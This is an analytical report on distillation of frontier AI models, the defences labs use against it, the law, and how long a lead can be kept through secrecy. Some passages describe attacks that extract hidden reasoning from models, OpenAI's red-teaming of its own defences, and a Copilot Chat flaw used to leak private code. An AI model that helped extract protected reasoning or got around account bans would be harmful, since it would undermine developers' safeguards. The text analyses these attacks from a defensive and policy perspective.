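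By this account, start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depend more on distillation than the AI teams inside ByteDance, Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can use data from their companies' other businesses. But the September accusations also cover Alibaba, and its own researchers described in April 2025 how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to prepare training material for smaller Qwen models. A large company may well distil because it is cheap, even if it could manage without it.

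Interconnected argues that a domestic data industry would be easy to build if there were demand, and that losing access to American outputs would probably be a temporary setback for some labs. Other models could also fill part of the gap. Lambert observes that many models are now good enough at mathematics to serve as teachers, and he expected Claude's advantage in teaching agent skills to shrink within months.

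As an invented example, suppose frontier outputs make a follower three times as efficient, and paid experts and other models would eventually make it twice as efficient. Without the outputs, the follower would at first lose the full threefold gain, which is 4.9 months at g = 15 and 3.9 months at g = 30. Once the substitutes were in place, it would be less efficient by a factor of only 1.5, or 1.8 months at g = 15 and 1.4 months at g = 30.

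## API restrictions and terms of service as defences against distillation

Frontier labs have made their models' outputs more expensive to collect, but followers still collect them, and no measurement shows that this has increased the labs' lead. By a rough calculation, stopping half of the collection would preserve less than a month of lead, and stopping 90% would preserve one or two months. Followers collect far more answers than some kinds of training need, so they can keep most of the benefit with only a small share of the answers.

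### Terms of service

The easiest defence to adopt is a clause in the customer's contract. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the terms for GPT and Claude generally forbid customers to use the API to build competing language models. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the Chinese campaigns they had found broke their terms. Such a clause can deter a company that uses its own name and fears losing its account, but it does little against one that the lab already refuses to serve.

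The labs have seldom enforced the clause, even against customers they could identify. Before the Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a lab restricting a company's accounts. When asked in court whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly." The terms have therefore also failed to keep outputs from domestic followers, and bans on Chinese customers cannot stop those companies.

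Strict enforcement would hurt academics and small companies first, because they use their own names and often can't tell what the clause covers. Lambert's example is a developer who uses GPT's answers to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, then trains another model on that text. It isn't clear whether the second model counts as distilled from GPT.

### Regional bans and identity checks

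Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The ban stops Chinese companies from buying access openly, including the many that only want to use the model. But the developers that Anthropic most wants to exclude have bought access through intermediaries. Despite the ban, three Chinese labs collected the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

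Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent customers had exploited most. These routes are meant to give easy access to people with little money or track record, so students, researchers and founders bear most of the inconvenience. Checking the account holder also doesn't show the lab who will end up with the answers.

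### Detecting bulk collection

Limits on how much each customer can use seem unlikely to work well against distillers, who don't appear to use each account much more heavily than honest customers do. Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). That averages 27 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer working with Claude could exceed in a morning. Some accounts were probably much busier than the average, but a limit low enough to stop the rest would also stop ordinary work.

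Labs therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but is clearly part of a distillation campaign when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

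Small campaigns are harder to spot. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total Anthropic reported. Google found one campaign of just over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the large labs' joint safety body, acknowledges that every collection method it describes also has innocent uses. A company testing its own software may well ask a frontier model to grade thousands of answers and explain the grades. Toner expects many measures against distillation to flag legitimate customers.

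OpenAI shuts down whole networks of linked accounts at once. It closes thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and the rate rose sharply in summer 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The number of closed accounts measures OpenAI's effort better than its success. The number could have risen because OpenAI got better at detection or because more people were distilling, and distillers may already have collected the answers they wanted before an account was closed. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced those it banned.

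A follower that loses access to one lab's models can also turn to another's, which is why the labs share what they find. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same activity helped it identify the company responsible. Antitrust law limits this cooperation. Toner heard in private conversations that the companies' lawyers advise them to share less than they could, and she wants the Justice Department to clarify what is allowed. Sharing also puts honest customers at risk, because one lab's mistaken suspicion could lead several labs to cut them off.

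### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

Labs can also sell answers that are less useful for training. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. According to 新智元's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI tested the effect by training copies of the same base model either on a stronger model's exact reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks.

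The difference narrowed after a short round of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact reasoning still did better when OpenAI let both groups think for as long as the test allowed, but those trained on summaries did better with a small computing budget. Students evidently learn a good deal from summaries, so hiding the reasoning removes only part of distillation's benefit.

Followers have tried to get the hidden text anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in the first week of July 2026 and aimed to make OpenAI's models reveal their protected reasoning. The operators did not break the encryption or access stored conversations. OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse such requests, added filters that check outputs for leaked reasoning, and limited how customers can reuse reasoning from earlier in a conversation.

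OpenAI tested these defences by having six AI models attack them. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for extracting reasoning from the current exchange fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. If each successful attempt produced one example, collecting that many would have taken about 1.5 million attempts at the old 54% success rate. At 0.9%, the higher of the two new rates, it would take about 89 million, three times the number of exchanges in Alibaba's campaign. However, real attackers may find methods that OpenAI's six models did not, and a single new method could raise the rate again.

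Hiding a model's reasoning takes away something customers have paid for. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that businesses running AI agents need the reasoning to trace errors, because it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone off course. Without it, a faulty process may run for longer before anyone notices. OpenAI can still read the full reasoning, but the customer usually knows better what the agent was supposed to do.

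A lab can also change the answers it gives a suspected distiller. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend targeted changes of this kind, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. But the agencies also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. If the lab's suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers and cannot tell why.

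Watermarking a model's outputs would do more to prove distillation than to prevent it. The lab makes its model favour certain words in a secret pattern too faint for readers to notice. If a student model trains on enough marked text, traces of the pattern may appear in its own writing, although they can fade as the follower processes the text. The watermark does little harm to honest users as long as it doesn't make the writing worse. It could help settle accusations that currently rest on trust. Kratsios, the White House science director, did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking parts of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

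### Limited releases

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, so Chinese developers could not buy answers of similar quality until the slightly weaker Fable 5 came out nine weeks later. The restriction is very unlikely to have delayed them by more than nine weeks, and it probably delayed them by less, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale and could still supply useful training data.

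If the American accusations are correct, Moonshot was distilling Fable 5 within six weeks of its public release. In that case, a limited release only postpones distillation, unless the lab never sells a comparable model to the public.

Limiting the model to a group of partners also keeps it from everyone else. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software makers outside the group had to wait for similar help, although attackers also had to wait for access.

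### What the law can do

A lab can close a customer's account for breaking the contract, and it can sue. To gain anything from suing, it has to find out who was behind the account, show what the breach cost and collect the money, which is difficult if the company is in China and has little property elsewhere. Distillation is not theft under American intellectual property law, though labs and politicians often call it that.

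*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that copyright and patents give labs little protection against distillation. Copyright protects a lab's software, which distillation doesn't copy. It does not protect text without a human author, so the lab doesn't own most of its model's answers. Training on those answers does not reproduce a patented invention, and the labs have not argued that it does.

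A trade-secret claim requires that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes proceed. But that case also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

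Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract this reasoning, which weakens that premise. OpenAI makes some effort to protect its models' reasoning, so it would have a stronger claim over stolen reasoning than over ordinary answers. Toner mentions another possible argument, that using distillation to recreate a rival's training data could amount to acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

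The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may be more useful. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act, but evading a block can be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. Sokhansanj thinks that distillers who return under false identities after a lab has cut them off could be liable too. Account bans and identity checks may therefore help a lab in court even when they fail to keep a follower out. But Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China.

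The White House took up the issue in April 2026, when Kratsios wrote in a memorandum quoted by ASIS, an association for security professionals, that "coordinated campaigns systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". The memorandum evidently left the legal position open, because the following month Anthropic was asking for a law to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

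The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would allow sanctions and create a public list of offenders. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. Critics also say it requires too little evidence before the government names a company, and they would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

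A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST would first have to write a definition of a distillation attack that excludes ordinary sharing between developers.

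Just Security's article argues that the government can act without waiting for Congress. It describes the labs' own defences as triage, because a company that distils successfully faces almost no penalty. It proposes starting with the Entity List, a US export blacklist, and moving on to financial sanctions if the companies keep distilling. The threat of sanctions could deter a company that depends on American chips or foreign customers. But Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, and in June 2026 it released a model only six months behind the frontier. The article also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

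Sokhansanj thinks sanctions would be better at punishing distillation than at preventing it. Lambert worries more that they would hurt American researchers. If sanctions made it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models, academics and small companies would lose most of the models they build on, and he thinks widely used replacements would take at least six months to develop.

### Signs of an effect

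The labs have kept finding new campaigns since their first big disclosures. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026. By the end of September, the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and OpenAI had linked people associated with the company to part of the July campaign. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges exceeded the total in Anthropic's February report. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but nothing in the figures suggests that exposure discouraged anyone.

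The followers' models haven't fallen noticeably further behind either. Moonshot's estimated lag was four to five months in July and about three in December. The estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the gap shrank, but there is no sign in them that restrictions widened it much. Moonshot might have been closer without the restrictions.

The main hint that these defences have had an effect is the delay to the next Chinese flagship models. Cornelißen attributes the delay partly to the defences, but the new chip rules will make it hard to isolate how much they contributed. OpenAI announced its strongest protections for hidden reasoning only in November, too late to have affected any of the models in these comparisons.

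### Months preserved by stopping part of the collection

Nobody has published an estimate of how many months a partial closure would preserve, so this calculation is illustrative. It uses the previous section's range for the efficiency gain from distillation, twofold to fourfold, which converts to 2.4 to 4.9 months at g = 30. Suppose a follower collects 60 billion tokens, which is within the range that Lambert's assumptions imply for Moonshot. The number of months preserved depends on how much of the benefit comes from the first few billion tokens.

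| How the benefit grows with the amount collected | Half stopped | Nine tenths stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1.2 to 2.4 months | 2.2 to 4.4 months |
| By the same number of months with each tenfold increase | 0.2 to 0.5 months | 0.8 to 1.6 months |
| Not at all beyond a few billion tokens | None | None |

The middle row assumes that the benefit starts at 60 million tokens, so the follower's 60 billion tokens are three tenfold increases above that starting point. Losing nine tenths of the tokens undoes one of those increases and removes a third of the benefit. Losing half removes a tenth. In the bottom row, the follower loses none of the benefit, because even a tenth of its collection is six billion tokens, more than the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. At g = 15, all the figures are about a quarter higher.

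The middle row is probably the most realistic. Proportional losses are unlikely, because a follower that could collect only a tenth as much would keep its most valuable requests and drop the rest. But skills such as coding and operating a computer cover so many kinds of task that a few billion tokens probably wouldn't give the full benefit.

The calculation counts only the loss of volume, but hiding the reasoning also makes each remaining answer less useful, so it could preserve more time. OpenAI's experiment suggests that hiding the reasoning does have this effect, but the reported results can't be converted into an efficiency gain.

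These estimates are much lower than some claims made in Washington. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, said that every month of keeping adversaries from stealing American progress "is a month we gain". That would be true only if followers made no progress of their own. Because new outputs mostly replace old ones, even stopping distillation completely would preserve at most about five months at g = 30, and the lead would not keep growing after that.

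Anthropic's *2028* paper says that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. It does not say how much each would contribute. If the lead starts at six months, it would have to grow by six to 18 months to reach that range. If stopping distillation adds no more than five months, chip controls and the leader's own growth would have to add the rest.

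### Sealing an API and what followers would do instead

A lab can gain time even if it cannot stop every distiller. OpenAI's stated aim is to leave distillers with less material, at a higher price and after a longer wait. Critics object that nobody can fully protect a product that is for sale, and Lambert expects, probably correctly, that Chinese companies will keep collecting outputs even if the United States bans the practice. The table suggests that modest reductions in collection achieve little, so a defence that stops half of it may not be worth much inconvenience to customers.

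Some followers may have little need for frontier models' outputs. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek is one of China's strongest developers even though it collected far fewer of Claude's answers than Moonshot or MiniMax did. That comparison covers only Claude, however, and the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling other models too. Interconnected argues that limited releases would change little because the labs inside large technology companies depend less on distillation.

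Independent labs, including Moonshot, which built the strongest Chinese models in the recent comparisons, have more to lose. Slowing Moonshot would lengthen the American lead over China, but only until another Chinese lab became the closest follower. If Moonshot were four months behind and a less dependent Chinese rival were five, setting Moonshot back by three months would add only one month to the lead.

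Followers can also learn from open-weight models, which API restrictions don't affect. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, so distilling from them clearly works. Open-weight models are less useful to the developers closest to the frontier, such as Moonshot, which already makes some of the best ones and could learn much from few others. If API restrictions worked, Moonshot would have to rely more on paid experts and its own reinforcement learning, which would take longer.

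Kevin Xu suggests in Interconnected that the United States might do better to let some distillation continue. Companies that depend on a stronger model may never learn the techniques needed to overtake it, and cutting them off would force them to learn. Representative Pat Harrigan, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. He thinks China is content to stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, and will use the money it saves to leap ahead if the American market falters.

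Neither of them shows that Chinese developers are holding back. DeepSeek developed much of R1's reasoning through its own reinforcement learning, and Xu concedes that capable developers can surpass the model they learned from whether or not its owner cuts them off. Lambert accepts that a cut-off would lengthen the American lead in the short term but risk stronger competition later. A leader might accept that trade-off if it expects to need its lead within a year or two, but it has more reason to worry about what its rivals would learn if it is planning for a decade.

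## How long secret training methods stay secret

A follower that can no longer buy a leader's outputs can still copy its methods. In the best-documented cases, rivals reproduced most of a breakthrough within about four to seven months of seeing it work, while knowing little about how its inventors had done it. Keeping a method secret therefore gains a leader only the extra time its rivals need to find it themselves. Under illustrative assumptions, this preserves about three months of lead.

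### What makes a method worth stealing

Some algorithmic insights fit in a sentence. One is that, for a fixed amount of compute, a smaller network trained on more text often does better than a larger one trained on less. Developers had previously built very large networks and trained them on comparatively little text. Another is speculative decoding, which makes a finished model faster by having a small model draft the next few words and the large one check them. Both are public now. Other insights take much longer to describe, and a lab's whole training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

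Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the properties that determine how easily an insight leaks and how much a rival gains from it. The table gives rough judgements of these examples on five of those properties.

| Property | Rule for dividing compute | Speculative decoding | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A sentence | A short description | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Who needs access | People who plan training runs | Engineers who run the finished model | Many teams, each needing a part |
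| Visibility from outside | Hardly any | Some, from the model's speed | Hardly any |
| Transferability | Almost any language model | Most models that write text | Mainly labs with similar chips and software |
| Shelf life | Until a rival runs the same experiments | Until a rival has the same idea | Short, because the lab keeps changing it |

The shelf life of a secret training method matters most for calculating a lead in months. It ends when a better method replaces the secret one or when the rival discovers the secret independently.

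Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. They give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An insight can also exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads at the same time, so locking down the code protects only one copy.

### How methods get out

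Engineers at competing firms have good reasons to talk to each other. As von Hippel explained in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), much specialised know-how is never published, developing it in-house is slow and expensive, and the people most likely to have it work for competitors. AI researchers also meet at conferences and parties, where an intelligence officer can steer a friendly technical conversation towards useful information. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human sources as the most serious threat to the secrecy of insights.

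A leak can reveal a secret training method with very little information. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts the loss of one kilobyte a month (about 170 words) as a serious leak if it comes from the ten most important kilobytes of a lab's recent work. Dean puts a frontier model's weights at two terabytes, or two billion times as much. He thought in April 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights, though labs may have tightened office security since.

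A researcher who changes jobs can take much more. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading lab had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Some former employees may not realise that what they know is secret, because it has become part of how they work.

Most methods used to spread through publication. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances after years of publishing almost everything.

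A released product also reveals some methods. Rivals can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its answers and speed, and researchers have extracted one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary API access. Other labs also put much more effort into repeating an approach once they know it works, an effect Epoch AI compares to that of the first four-minute mile.

Outright theft is the hardest route to measure because nobody can count the thefts that remain undiscovered. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced new charges against a Chinese national accused of uploading a major technology company's proprietary information and leaving to start a company. *Situational Awareness* describes what appears to be the same case, an arrest in early 2024 over AI code taken from Google in 2022 or 2023. The code may therefore have been stolen a year or more before the public heard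 about it. AI tools have created another way to steal code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, to extract source code and access keys from private repositories.

### How quickly rivals have followed

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. Part of that ten-point gap may therefore have come from compute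 rather than secrecy.

Reasoning models spread at least as fast. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead of the full version of o1 in Epoch AI's capability data by 31 March 2025, six and a half months after o1-preview, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI's newsletter also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

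These intervals start when the public first saw the product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 earlier, so it likely had sole use of the method for more than four months. DeepSeek might also have taken longer if it had never seen o1.

A lab with a working copy of a training method doesn't necessarily get its full benefit. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year once reasoning models arrived, compared with six points per year for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models produced this speed-up in 2024. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from reasoning training, arriving about a year late, though many people credit AI coding assistants.

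If so, the delay widened the gap considerably. A rival that gained six points in a year while the leader gained 14 would fall eight points further behind, or about seven months at the leader's new pace. Anthropic may have lacked know-how about running reinforcement learning at large scale that nobody could infer from o1. It may also have had other priorities. The two-week rumour and the one-year delay could both be true, so any single figure for how long a secret lasts is rather doubtful.

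Other industries seem to have leaked more slowly. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that detailed information about a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. News of a decision to develop one took 12 to 18 months on average to reach them. Mansfield measured the time until rivals had the information, while the AI times run until rivals had a working copy, so comparing the two probably understates the difference in speed.

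### Time to leak and time to rediscover

A simple model turns these delays into months of lead. Let L be the number of months between the leader's first use of a method and the day a follower learns it through a leak. Let R be the number of months the follower would need to get the method without that leak. Closing the leak keeps the method exclusive for an extra R − L months:

months preserved = (R − L) × ln(a) / ln(g)

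Here a is the factor by which better methods raise the leader's efficiency each year and, as before, g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute.

Suppose R is nine months and L is three. Preventing the leak then leaves the follower's methods nine months out of date instead of three, so it misses another six months of the leader's research. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, those six months make the leader √6 times as efficient, or about 2.4. At g = 30, that adds 3.2 months to the lead, so each month of extra secrecy preserves only about half a month of lead.

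The figures of nine and three months are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a typical method. The table shows how much the answer depends on them when a = 6 and g = 30.

| Follower finds the method alone after | Leak after 1 month | Leak after 3 months | Leak after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | none |
| 9 months | 4.2 months | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
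| 12 months | 5.8 months | 4.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.1 months | 11.1 months | 9.5 months |

Better security may only delay a leak. If it raises L, the time until a leak, from three months to five, it preserves about one month of lead. The time a follower needs to train a new model doesn't affect this result if it is the same whether the follower stole the method or discovered it.

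R also depends on what the leader sells. A follower that can study a product will usually find the method behind it sooner, so a leader that sells the product loses part of the benefit of hiding the method. Methods that leave no visible trace, such as a way of cleaning training data, probably stay secret longest. A shortage of chips also lengthens R, because followers need chips to run the experiments required to rediscover a method.

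The formula counts all the leader's progress in methods as secret, so it overstates what secrecy can protect. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared methods from proprietary ones. For 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed any advantage that a developer's models still had after adjusting for compute and release period to that developer's "secret sauce".

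Shared progress contributed more than twice as much as proprietary methods between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period. If only 30% of the gain from methods were proprietary, the 3.2 months in the example would shrink to about one month. Among small, efficient models, shared progress and proprietary methods contributed about equally, which would leave 1.7 months. However, the estimate for OpenAI has a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. A company's "secret sauce" can also include its datasets and the models it distils from.

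Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. Specialisation and data errors explain some of the difference, but it still suggests that knowing a lab's methods doesn't guarantee that anyone, including the lab, can match its best model.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to be worth far more. In 2024 he wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" within a few years. He estimated that methods were already making training about three times as efficient each year, with further gains from unlocking abilities that models already had. He thought developers were about to run out of text to train on. He expected American labs to find a way past that limit, probably through reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and China to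 be stuck without it. But he predicted the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

The rediscovery model can be used to calculate how long the secrets would have to last. If methods improve sixfold a year, a leader needs to be 15 months ahead in methods to have the equivalent of ten times the compute, and 31 months ahead for 100 times. At Aschenbrenner's threefold rate, those leads would have to be about two years and four years.

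He was largely right about the importance of new methods. OpenAI released o1-preview about three months after he wrote, and reinforcement learning became the main new source of progress. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains also supports his view, as does a comparison of training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that set records, used no more than 10²⁶, and backslashN relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Training compute therefore fell 40-fold in about a year while the models improved. The GPT-4.5 figure is an outsider's estimate and could easily be much too high, but even if it were ten times too high, the reduction would still be fourfold.

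Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to contradict Aschenbrenner. But their data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. Their study therefore mostly describes the period before the breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Aschenbrenner seems to have been wrong about how long rivals would need to catch up. DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model within months, and no public evidence shows that it stole the method. He could reply that Chinese labs are close behind because the secrets leaked, and the small gap is consistent with either explanation. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Even if that were true, so that L was zero, stopping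 the downloads would preserve only 4.7 months of lead against a follower that could find each method by itself in nine months. Aschenbrenner's claim requires methods that a well-funded follower could not work out until at least 15 months after the leader began using them. Followers worked out the methods behind AlphaFold 2 and o1 sooner than that, but both systems had been shown to the public. Methods that never become visible may stay secret longer, but outsiders have few examples of them because they are hidden.

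Epoch AI is much more sceptical about what followers gain from copying. It argues that copying alone can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because knowledge flows in both directions. Frontier labs read the papers that followers publish. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from universities with few chips to labs with many. Epoch AI also cites an economic study that found a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research, though it concedes that market value isn't directly comparable with efficiency.

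The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different baselines. Epoch AI's point is that a follower that copied every method instantly would be as efficient as the leader but would still trail because it has less compute. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would be 8.1 months behind at g = 30. If it had to find each method itself, nine months after the leader, it would be about 13 months behind. Leaks could therefore save a follower several months without letting it catch up. The two sides still disagree about how long rediscovery takes, and the known cases favour Epoch AI.

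### Domestic rivals and the movement of staff

Hiring helps domestic rivals most. An employee can join one without moving abroad, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. A domestic rival with a similar number of chips can also make full use of what the new employee knows, including methods that, as Davidson notes, help more in larger training runs.

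Companies increasingly respond by suing. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the weak protection that other intellectual property law gives to AI. The most prominent recent dispute is about hardware. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI's recruiting had involved pressure on Apple employees to disclose sensitive information, as So (2026) reported in *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*. A month later Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. By late November OpenAI had countersued over its own trade secrets, according to Hines (2026) in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. The companies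 were still exchanging claims after four months, about as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1. A lawsuit may deter other employees from taking secrets, but it is too slow to protect a method that would stay secret for only a few months.

Telling fewer people would protect secrets better. Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at each lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

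By a rough calculation, limiting how many people know a method could keep it secret for months longer. Suppose that 5% of the people who know it join a particular rival each year. The first of them arrives after about a week on average if 1,000 people know the method, and after about eight months if only 30 do. If the rival would find the method by itself in six months unless a new employee brought it sooner, the secret lasts about a week on average with 1,000 people and about four months with 30. At a = 6 and g = 30, that difference preserves about two months of lead, as much as the largest gap in the rough estimates for the leading American labs.

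The leader would get those two months only if its rivals didn't restrict access in the same way. If every lab did, each would lose what it now learns from the others, and two equally inventive labs would stay level while both advanced more slowly. Epoch AI notes that the labs with the most compute often poach researchers from their competitors. A leader that attracts the best of them may gain more than it loses when researchers move between labs.

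## Why one theft of model weights can erase a lead

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do at once, whereas training methods usually leak one at a time and help a follower only after it trains a new model. If the stolen model is new, the theft could cut a seven-month lead to one month within weeks. The leader would then pull ahead again, because the thief doesn't get the leader's chips or its next model, but under simple assumptions a full recovery would take six to 12 months. A leader that had planned to use its lead to pause during that time would have almost none left.

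### The course of a theft

Once a follower gets a stolen model running, the gap falls to:

gap after the theft = age of the stolen model + time needed to get it running

After a theft, the leader's remaining lead is the stolen model's age when it was copied plus the time the follower needs to get it running. The age counts from the day the leader first had a model that good. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead when thieves copy its best model, which it finished two weeks earlier. If the follower's engineers need another two weeks to get the model running, the lead falls to one month.

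After that, the gap depends on how fast the follower can improve on what it stole:

gap *m* months later = gap when the model first runs + (1 − *p*) × *m*

Here *p* is the follower's pace as a share of the leader's. If *p* is zero, the follower can run the stolen model but not improve it, and falls another month behind each month. If *p* is one, the gap stays at one month. The table shows the same hypothetical theft in two cases.

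| Time | Follower can only run the stolen model (*p* = 0) | Follower improves it at half the leader's pace (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the theft | 7 months | 7 months |
| Stolen model starts running | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months later | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months later | 7 months | 4 months |
| 12 months later | 7 months | 7 months |

In the first case, the follower keeps up its own research, and its own models stay seven months behind the leader's. After six months they are as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer makes a difference and the gap stops growing at seven months. The second case would apply if the leader's effective compute grew 30-fold a year and the follower's only about 5.5-fold.

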